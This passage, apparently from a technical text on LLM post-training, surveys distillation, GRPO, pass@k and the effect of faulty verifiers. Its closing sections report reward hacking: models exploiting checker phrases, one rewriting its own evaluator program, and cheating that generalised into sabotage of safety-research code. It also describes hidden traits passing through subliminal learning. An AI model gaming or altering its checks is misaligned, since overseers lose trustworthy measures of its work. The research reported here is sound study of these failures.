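Both forms of KL divergence are zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and positive otherwise, so the loss is smallest when the student copies the teacher exactly, errors included. If a teacher writes the faulty median function 20% of the time, a student that always wrote the correct one would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Each correct function would have a slightly negative total advantage, so further training would teach the student to make mistakes.

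This argument describes the result of completely successful training, but students in an early test fell far short of it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of other people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

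The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, one model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely inaccurate. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of factual questions and answers, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT more broadly would take either a far larger and more varied dataset or a better base model.

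Developers have since had larger datasets and stronger base models. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, describe OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million questions and answers that include the teacher's written reasoning. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, gives its size as about 10 billion tokens, more than 60 times Gudibande's largest dataset. SFT on this text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 12 mathematics, code and science benchmarks from 24.0 to 55.3. The 2023 result therefore seems to reflect small datasets and weak base models more than a general limit on imitation.

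Distillation can also replace ordinary next-token training during pretraining. The student still trains on web text, but its target at each position is the teacher's probabilities for the next token rather than the token that actually follows. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out when this is worthwhile. They measured each model's average loss in predicting real text. A teacher's size and length of training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for longer was as useful as a large one with the same loss.

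With enough data or computing power, students that learned directly from text did at least as well as distilled ones. Distillation was more efficient only if the budget was below a certain level, which rises with the size of the student, and the teacher already existed or would have further uses. For a single student without an existing teacher, Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training. In pretraining, then, a teacher helps a student reach a given level sooner but doesn't raise the level it could eventually reach.

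Some of their students predicted text better than their teachers did. The argument about exact copies doesn't apply to these students, because they weren't exact copies. Burns and colleagues' strong students surpassed their weak supervisors in a similar way, by failing to learn some of the supervisors' mistakes.

### Choosing a teacher

Busbridge and colleagues found that a stronger teacher improves the student only up to a point, so the strongest available model may not be the best choice for distillation. As they improved the teacher, the student improved at first, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. The divergence between the two models rose throughout, so better teachers were harder for the student to imitate. The researchers attribute this effect, known as the capacity gap, to a difference in what the two models can learn. A difference in size is only one possible cause.

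In post-training, too, a stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues had several teachers answer the same questions, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 answers from each. With coding questions, the student averaged 44.2 across eight benchmarks after training on answers from QwQ-32B, 42.3 after DeepSeek-R1, and 29.0 after Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B was also the best teacher for mathematics and science. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model, beating QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming benchmark, and by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics exam questions. The experiments do not explain why QwQ-32B was the better teacher.

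Thinking Machines compared two teachers for on-policy distillation into an 8-billion-parameter base model. The finished 8-billion-parameter model from the same family was a slightly better teacher than the 32-billion-parameter one.

The experiments of Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show a larger difference. One of their teachers was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter student that they had trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Another was a model of 30 billion parameters. These are average scores on four sets of competition problems:

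| Student and teacher | Student before | After SFT on teacher text | After on-policy distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B student, 4B teacher | 15.4 | not reported | 46.5 | 46.0 |
| 4B student, 30B teacher | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 59.7 |
| 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 59.7 |

The larger teacher scored nearly 14 points higher than the smaller one, but its 4-billion-parameter student ended up about 4 points lower than the smaller teacher's student. The smaller teacher had the advantage of starting as an exact copy of the student, so the student could in principle reproduce everything it did. It had also been trained on the same problems that Yang's team used for distillation.

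A teacher can also be too similar to its student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for successful distillation: the models must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must be able to do something the student didn't encounter in its own training. A teacher with a higher score doesn't necessarily meet the second condition. When the researchers distilled a stronger student from weaker teachers in its own family, teachers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gave it much the same training signal.

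Zhang explains both failures in terms of the grades. If teacher and student give nearly the same probabilities, the advantages are close to zero and the student learns little. If the probabilities are far apart, the teacher favours tokens that the student almost never samples. A useful teacher has to give different probabilities from the student but favour tokens that the student sometimes samples. Test scores don't measure this, so developers may have to try several teachers on a small dataset, as Guha's team did.

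### Doing better than the teacher

A student can outperform its teacher if it trains on something better than the teacher's usual output, such as a filtered version of that output. Suppose a teacher solves half the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A developer samples 16 answers to each problem and keeps only the correct ones. This leaves at least one correct answer to nearly all of the easier problems and about 81% of the harder ones. A student that learned to reproduce these answers would solve about 91% of the set. The improvement comes from whatever identified the correct answers, such as an executable check, and it doesn't extend to problems the teacher never solves.

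Guha and colleagues had less encouraging results from filtering. They generated 63,200 answers for each subject, applied various filters, and trained students on 31,600 of the answers that remained. For mathematics questions, students scored 64.8 on mathematics benchmarks when trained on a random half of the answers, 61.4 when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified, and 65.6 when trained on all 63,200. No filter in any subject did clearly better than keeping every answer, so the final recipe does not filter answers.

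One possible explanation is that filters remove hard problems. In the example above, with one answer per problem, the harder half would supply just a tenth of the correct answers. A wrong answer can also contain a lot of sound reasoning. These students were much weaker than their teacher, so they could still learn a lot from its flawed answers. The experiments don't show whether filtering would help a student nearly as strong as its teacher.

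Yang, Liu and colleagues took a different approach, called reward extrapolation. It starts from the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. In the RLHF formula from the previous section, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's starting probability by an amount that depends on its score. The calculation also works in reverse. If a response has become more probable than it was before training, its score must have been above average. This gives an implicit reward for any response:

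log(teacher probability / reference probability)

The reference is normally the model from which the teacher started. For each prompt, this recovers the original reward up to a scale and a constant, provided that the teacher's training reached the ideal solution. The student then learns to maximise

average of w × implicit reward − KL(student ‖ reference)

where w is the extrapolation factor. When w is 1, the reference probabilities cancel out and this becomes ordinary on-policy distillation. The ideal student gives each response a probability proportional to

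teacher probability × (teacher probability / reference probability)^(w − 1)

so a factor above 1 continues in the direction in which the teacher's training was already going.

Suppose the reference model writes a correct median function 20% of the time, and reinforcement learning has raised this to 80% in the teacher. With w at 0.5, the ideal student is correct 50% of the time. With w at 1, it matches the teacher's 80%, and with w at 1.25, it reaches 89%. But a w above 1 also amplifies declines. If the teacher's training had lowered its success on some other task from 50% to 20%, a w of 1.25 would lower the student's to about 15%.

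In Yang's experiments with the 4-billion-parameter teachers, a factor of 1.25 gave the student an average of 48.0 in mathematics, compared with the teacher's 46.0. In coding, the student scored 62.1 and its teacher 61.2. The researchers checked whether the mathematics teacher had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its average to only 46.9, while the student had needed 50 steps of distillation to reach 48.0.

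These leads are small. A factor of 1.5 made training unstable and could lower the scores. Yang's team suggest that the student starts to exploit errors in the implicit reward, much as models trained with RLHF exploit errors in a reward model. Responses also grew longer as the factor increased, possibly because the implicit reward favours length.

With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, reward extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 42.6 to 45.3 and the 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 23.1 to 25.4, but both remained far below the teacher's 59.7. The reference model was the student's starting model, so the implicit reward mixed the effects of the teacher's training with differences between the two models that existed before that training. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference improved the results, but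 outside developers often lack access to that version.

A model can serve as its own teacher if it has extra information. Lambert describes how the software company Cursor used this method to train a coding model called Composer 2.5. A judge compares the model's work with a list of common bugs and, where it finds one, inserts a hint into the text. The model is then trained to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produces with the hint. For the median, a reminder about lists of even length might be enough to make `if` the most probable token after sorting. The student can learn to do this without the hint, but only if the model could already use the hint.

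### What else the student learns

Distillation can transfer any trait that affects the teacher's choice of tokens. In Yang's experiments, ordinary on-policy distillation reproduced the teacher's response length as well as its accuracy. In Gudibande's experiments, models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its confident tone but not its knowledge. A developer can at least notice length and tone by reading the training text.

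Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher can also pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The copy became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

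Subliminal learning may depend on other narrow conditions too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. Before training, their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but only 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained the whole model, the effect vanished.

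The transfer also depended on the prompt. The student was trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions, which include the model's name. When prompted without them, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Some preferences never transferred, and a Llama model showed no effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. However, the original study found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on those models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Checking the training data for correctness wouldn't prevent the effect, since the number lists contain no errors. Using an unrelated teacher might prevent it, but closely related models are often better teachers for on-policy distillation. These experiments used SFT on number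 lists, so they don't show whether a teacher that grades the student's own tokens passes on hidden traits in the same way.

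## How far can executable checks take a model?

Training on executable checks doesn't pull the model towards the ability of a particular person or teacher model. But the model has to produce some passing outputs before training can reinforce them, and many tasks have no executable check.

### From a verdict to an update

RLVR needs a rule for turning verdicts into changes to the model. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics. For each problem, it works as follows:

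1. The model samples a group of rollouts.
2. The check runs on each rollout and returns a reward, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives each rollout an advantage.
5. The update makes every token in a rollout more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

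Suppose a model writes eight median functions and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing function has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so if all the functions open with the same lines, the effects on those lines roughly cancel out, and the update mainly changes the places where the functions differ.

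The exact numbers depend on how the standard deviation is computed, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that there is more than one way. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven rather than eight gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs fewer computing resources than the older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a second model, which Yang and colleagues describe as comparable in size to the one in training. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. Like PPO, it limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model by comparing each token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it. If the limit is 20% and a token in a passing function started at 0.5, raising its probability beyond 0.6 doesn't further improve the training objective. The standard version also includes a KL penalty,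 but many recent experiments leave it out.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which almost all rollouts pass or almost all fail. Lambert explains that removing this step has the drawback of reducing the weight of problems with only a few correct answers. In a group of eight, the sizes of the advantages add up to 5.3 with one pass and 8.0 with four. Without the division, they add up to 1.75 and 4.0, so the problem with one pass falls from 66% to 44% of the weight of the problem with four.

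Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token wrong answer, which can favour long responses.

### Why checks have no built-in ceiling

RLVR gives the highest average reward to a model whose rollouts all pass the checks, even if no person or existing model could have written those rollouts. Distillation, by contrast, favours an exact copy of the teacher.

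The formula for the ideal RLHF solution also applies to executable checks. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and the KL penalty strength λ is 0.1, the odds of a passing response increase by a factor of about 22,000. A model that starts with a 20% pass rate would end up at 99.98%. But a response that starts with zero probability would still have zero probability.

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2017, is a well-known example of learning from outcomes. It played against itself, and the rules determined the winner. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on games between strong human players. That network predicted human moves better but played Go worse than the one trained on game outcomes.

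Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give two reasons why language models may not repeat this success. A language model has far more possible responses to explore than a Go program has moves. Its reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from scratch. Pretraining lets the model pass some checks early in training, but it also confines the search, because responses far from what the base model would write are mostly nonsense.

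Another advantage of self-play is that a program always gets some wins to learn from, because it plays an equal opponent and one side wins even when both play badly. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier for a weaker model, so a weak model may produce no correct solutions to learn from.

### Groups that teach nothing

If every rollout in a group fails or every rollout passes, each reward equals the group mean (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no signal. The standard deviation is also 0, so GRPO programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

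Suppose each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and pass with probability p^G. The share of groups that contain both passes and failures is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 97.2% | almost 100% |
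| 0.5 | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

With 16 rollouts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.2 gives a useful mix of passes and failures 97% of the time, but one with a pass rate of 0.001 does so only 1.6% of the time. Larger groups help, but the harder problem would need 693 rollouts for an even chance of a single pass. If the pass rate is exactly zero, no number of rollouts is enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms of this family can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

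A useful training problem has to match the model's ability. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem can be too hard for one model, useful for another and already mastered by a third. Developers often measure how hard problems are for their model before training it. For *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model make ten attempts at each of 393,000 exercises in predicting what a program does, and kept the 119,358 on which it succeeded no more than three times.

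Such a selection becomes outdated as the model improves. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes through the same mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of training weight on problems where at least seven of the eight rollouts passed rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

A method called DAPO discards uniform groups during training and samples more problems to replace them. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, this took roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as other methods.

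Partial credit can provide a training signal before any of the model's programs passes every test. When Tang and colleagues trained their model to write code, they set the reward to the share of unit tests passed. A median function that fails only on lists of even length then scores higher than one that always crashes, so a group of attempts can provide a signal even if all of them are wrong. But training may then reinforce a function that still contains an error.

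### Does RLVR add ability or concentrate it?

RLVR clearly raises the chance that a model's first answer is correct. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve new problems. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem with pass rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate it, researchers draw n samples, count the number c that pass, and calculate

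1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k responses picked from the n samples are all wrong. With two passes among eight samples, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training raises the first problem's pass rate to 60% and lowers the second's to zero, pass@1 triples to 30%, but pass@64 drops to 50%.

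Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, with tasks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models from which they had started caught up and overtook them. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 similar ones and on MATH500, an easier set:

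| Training steps | Competition pass@1 | Competition pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, with little loss of pass@256. On the competition problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The choice of algorithm also mattered slightly. Three of the six algorithms compared kept pass@256 on the competition problems at or just above the base model's level.

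The researchers also compared which problems each model could solve. On a set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those. In a test on only two problems, the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers.

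A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue's team read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The team also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the RLVR-trained model, it solved a larger share of problems than the base model at every k they tried. In their view, a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR mostly selects among those the model already has.

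These experiments show that base models can solve more problems than their pass@1 suggests. But a user who asks once gets pass@1 performance, and 256 attempts are useful only if something can identify a correct one. A large k also sets a low bar for calling something an existing ability because, as Yue's team acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution.

### New solutions and lost ones

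*ProRL* (2025) argues that longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks can lead a model to solutions its base model doesn't find. Chen and colleagues reply differently, accepting that pass@256 usually falls but arguing that the fall can hide new abilities.

If one of eight rollouts solves a problem, that suggests a pass rate of about 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is practically 100%, so more training on the problem can't improve it. Training can still make the model's answers less varied, which may lower its chances of solving other problems. In one experiment, continuing from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

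Chen's team tracked the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. This kind of evidence is noisy, because a base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It would solve about a quarter of such problems in another 256 attempts without any training.

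Another experiment, which provides stronger evidence, updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. The model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but this version gave every failure a reward of −1, which moved probability away from the wrong answers and towards responses the model hadn't yet sampled.

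The researchers then developed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no passes. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while an ordinary method lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On three of the four benchmarks, the new method's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, it was 10 points higher, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The results are stronger evidence that RLVR can preserve existing abilities than that it adds many new ones.

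The losses seem concentrated among problems that a model can solve but usually gets wrong. Most groups of sampled answers to such a problem may contain no answer that passes the check, and so nothing to reinforce, while updates from easier problems continue to change the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many of these rarely solved problems a model loses in training, because an average can hide the losses.

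Other work supports the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always picked the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. However, its average pass rate on them was 23.5%, so they weren't a strong test of whether RLVR can go beyond the base model. The paper also found that short training mainly taught the model to format its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

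Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in a 1-billion-parameter model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points tested during training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over the same period, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the model improved without representing these errors more clearly.

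The first of the 13 measurements came after 200 training steps, so the measurements couldn't show any earlier change. Pass@256 also rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. The researchers still interpret their results as sharpening of existing ability, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems.

The change that produces RLVR's improvements can be very simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, froze a base model and added one list of numbers to the output of each selected layer, the same for every input. On most tasks, this recovered more than 85% of the gain from full reinforcement learning. Such a small adjustment probably relies on abilities the model already has, but it could combine them into solutions that the base model would almost never produce.

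*Select and Improve* (2026) used synthetic problems to know exactly what a model had learned before reinforcement learning. A model could approach the problems by reasoning forwards or backwards. Some models learned only one of these strategies in SFT, from problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning extended their skills to problems of six to nine steps but never produced the missing strategy, and accuracy levelled off at about 60% for models that reasoned forwards and 50% for those that reasoned backwards. A model that had learned both strategies did better, because it could learn when to use each one.

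Both sides of the dispute could describe this result correctly. If a model succeeds 70% of the time on each step of a 20-step problem, it completes the solution 0.08% of the time, and its pass@256 is about 18%. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 98%, it completes the solution 67% of the time, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. The model hasn't learned any new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would probably have failed to solve in 256 attempts.

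*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also takes a middle position, that RLVR concentrates existing ability where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier models can now solve research-level mathematics problems, but their developers don't disclose how much of their training used human solutions, teacher models or executable checks. These results therefore don't show which source produced the ability.

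### Tasks without a check

Li and colleagues sort training tasks by how the results can be verified. Programs can verify a numerical answer, code or a formal proof. An environment can verify some actions, for example by showing whether an agent left a file in the required state. Other work, including much medical and safety advice, requires judgement. Yang and colleagues add creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for agents, where several results may be acceptable. Developers usually need a judge to produce a reward for such work.

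A check may not cover every aspect of a task. Tests of a median function don't measure whether other programmers can understand it, and matching the reference answer doesn't establish that the reasoning was valid. Among the hardest competition problems that their trained model solved, Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning for only four out of six. The check can also contain mistakes.

A model might improve at unchecked work by training on related tasks that have checks. Tang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between two programming tasks. They first trained a model to predict how programs run, including which line runs next and the values of variables. They then trained it to write code that passes unit tests. It averaged 57.1 on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 53.9 for a model that had only the code-writing training.

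The model was first trained on the teacher's examples, which may explain part of this difference. A model trained on similar examples but rewarded only for predicting a program's inputs and outputs scored 54.9, so questions about intermediate steps seem to have added about 2 points.

Transfer between checkable tasks also seems to depend on which tasks are involved. Cai and colleagues compared the vectors they had added to a model for different tasks. Training on one task tended to help more with another when the two tasks' vectors pointed in similar directions.

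Both studies measured transfer between tasks that have checks. Measuring improvement in essays or advice requires a judge, and a higher rating could reflect better reasoning or, as with ChatGPT's early imitators, just a more persuasive style. Researchers can avoid this problem by withholding a check from training and using it only for the final test, but that test covers only work that has a check.

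## What happens when a check is wrong?

An executable check can be wrong in two ways. It can accept a wrong output, which is called a false positive. If every test of the median function used a list of odd length, the student's faulty version would pass them all. A check can also reject a correct output, which is called a false negative. For example, a check that compares answers with the text "5.5" character by character rejects "11/2" and "5.50".

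The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, is 1 − FNR.

Whether a check more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones depends mostly on what the check does. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in RLVR and related training. Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and in general science only 35% to 58%. Small changes in settings also have a large effect. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all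 mathematically identical to the reference.

When a test suite is wrong, it usually accepts incorrect code, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof proves the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Random errors

Suppose a check makes its mistakes at random, and a share q of the model's rollouts are correct. Correct rollouts pass at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, so

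average reward = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR = FPR + q(TPR − FPR)

If a check passes 10% of wrong outputs (FPR) and rejects 20% of correct ones (FNR), TPR − FPR is 0.7. Raising the model's accuracy from 20% to 60% then increases its average reward from 0.24 to 0.52, a gain of 0.28 instead of the 0.40 a perfect check would give. If TPR − FPR is zero, accuracy has no effect on reward, so the model has nothing to learn from it. If the difference is negative, wrong outputs pass more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

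GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR, and divides by the standard deviation σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct rollout's average advantage then exceeds a wrong one's by (TPR − FPR)/σ.

By this formula, false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a perfect check gives a gap of 4.6 between correct and wrong rollouts. An FNR of 30% reduces the gap to 3.8, but an FPR of 30% reduces it to 1.5, even though TPR − FPR is 0.7 in both cases. At that FPR, nearly six wrong rollouts pass the check for every correct one.

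Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the true positive rate was higher than the false positive rate and fell when it was lower. When the difference was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The theory predicts that, without a KL penalty, all three would eventually reach the same accuracy, but real training runs have limited budgets and may end before then.

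In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model could tolerate a lot of noise on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the model's average score late in training was within 1 point of the 89.0 it scored without reversals. The score was 2 points below 89.0 at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

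Reversing every result in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 60% (0.8 − 0.2) of its size. Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more damage. With 10% of results reversed, the best score was 86.4, compared with 90.0 for clean rewards, although this comes from just two noisy runs.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model lost about 4 points in mathematics when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, even though the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

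### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Some of a check's errors are random, and a model can't seek them out. Others depend on what the output contains, and training can teach the model to produce that content. Suppose an exploit always passes while honest work passes 30% of the time. If a tenth of the rollouts use the exploit, the mean reward is 0.37, which gives the exploit an advantage of +1.3 and honest work an average advantage of −0.14. Training still reinforces the honest solutions that pass, but the exploit spreads faster. The gap between the two advantages shrinks as honest work passes more often, so training favors exploits most on problems the model finds hard.

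A model can learn to exploit errors in a check, which is called reward hacking and resembles the over-optimisation of reward models in RLHF. An error rate measured before training may not reveal the problem, because the check's false positive rate is low as long as the model rarely uses the exploit.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect check and trained models on sums with decimal numbers. With the correct check, one model reached about 86% accuracy. The planted errors had very different effects:

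| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects a common answer format | Delay, then nearly normal accuracy |
| Rejects answers in English | Longer delay while the model finds a way round the rule |
| Accepts answers near the correct one | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at about 64% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to about 0.6% |

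The model could add "Certainly" to the start of a normal solution, so it went on calculating correctly but was under little pressure to improve. With "Python", it wrote code, which it had no way to run, and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether the rollouts that contained it tended to be correct.

The check's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. Training went worse when the check accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided check accepted fewer wrong answers. The one-sided error seems to have pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

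Real test suites also make the same mistakes every time, but a model can't always learn to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks. Rewards for one version were based on the original tests, about three per task, and rewards for the other on about 105 extra tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On tasks kept out of training, the two versions finished 0.2 points apart, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75.

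About 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were definitely wrong, so the weak original tests rewarded real bugs. But the wrong programs shared no common trick. In the largest category, all 55 were different from each other, and the model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. The share of rewards going to these wrong programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. Larger models, longer training or more complicated tasks might give a different result.

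The results are much worse if a model can change the check itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could alter the program that evaluated its code. Its early attempts to do so failed and it temporarily stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of its rollouts used the exploit, and it solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

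Reward hacking can affect behaviour outside the tasks where it began. Zhang cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training became misaligned more broadly and, for example, tried to sabotage code for safety research. The researchers greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable. The model still cheated on the training tasks, but it no longer learned from this to break rules in general. This method limits the side effects of a faulty check but doesn't make the check more accurate.

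### Rules or models as checkers

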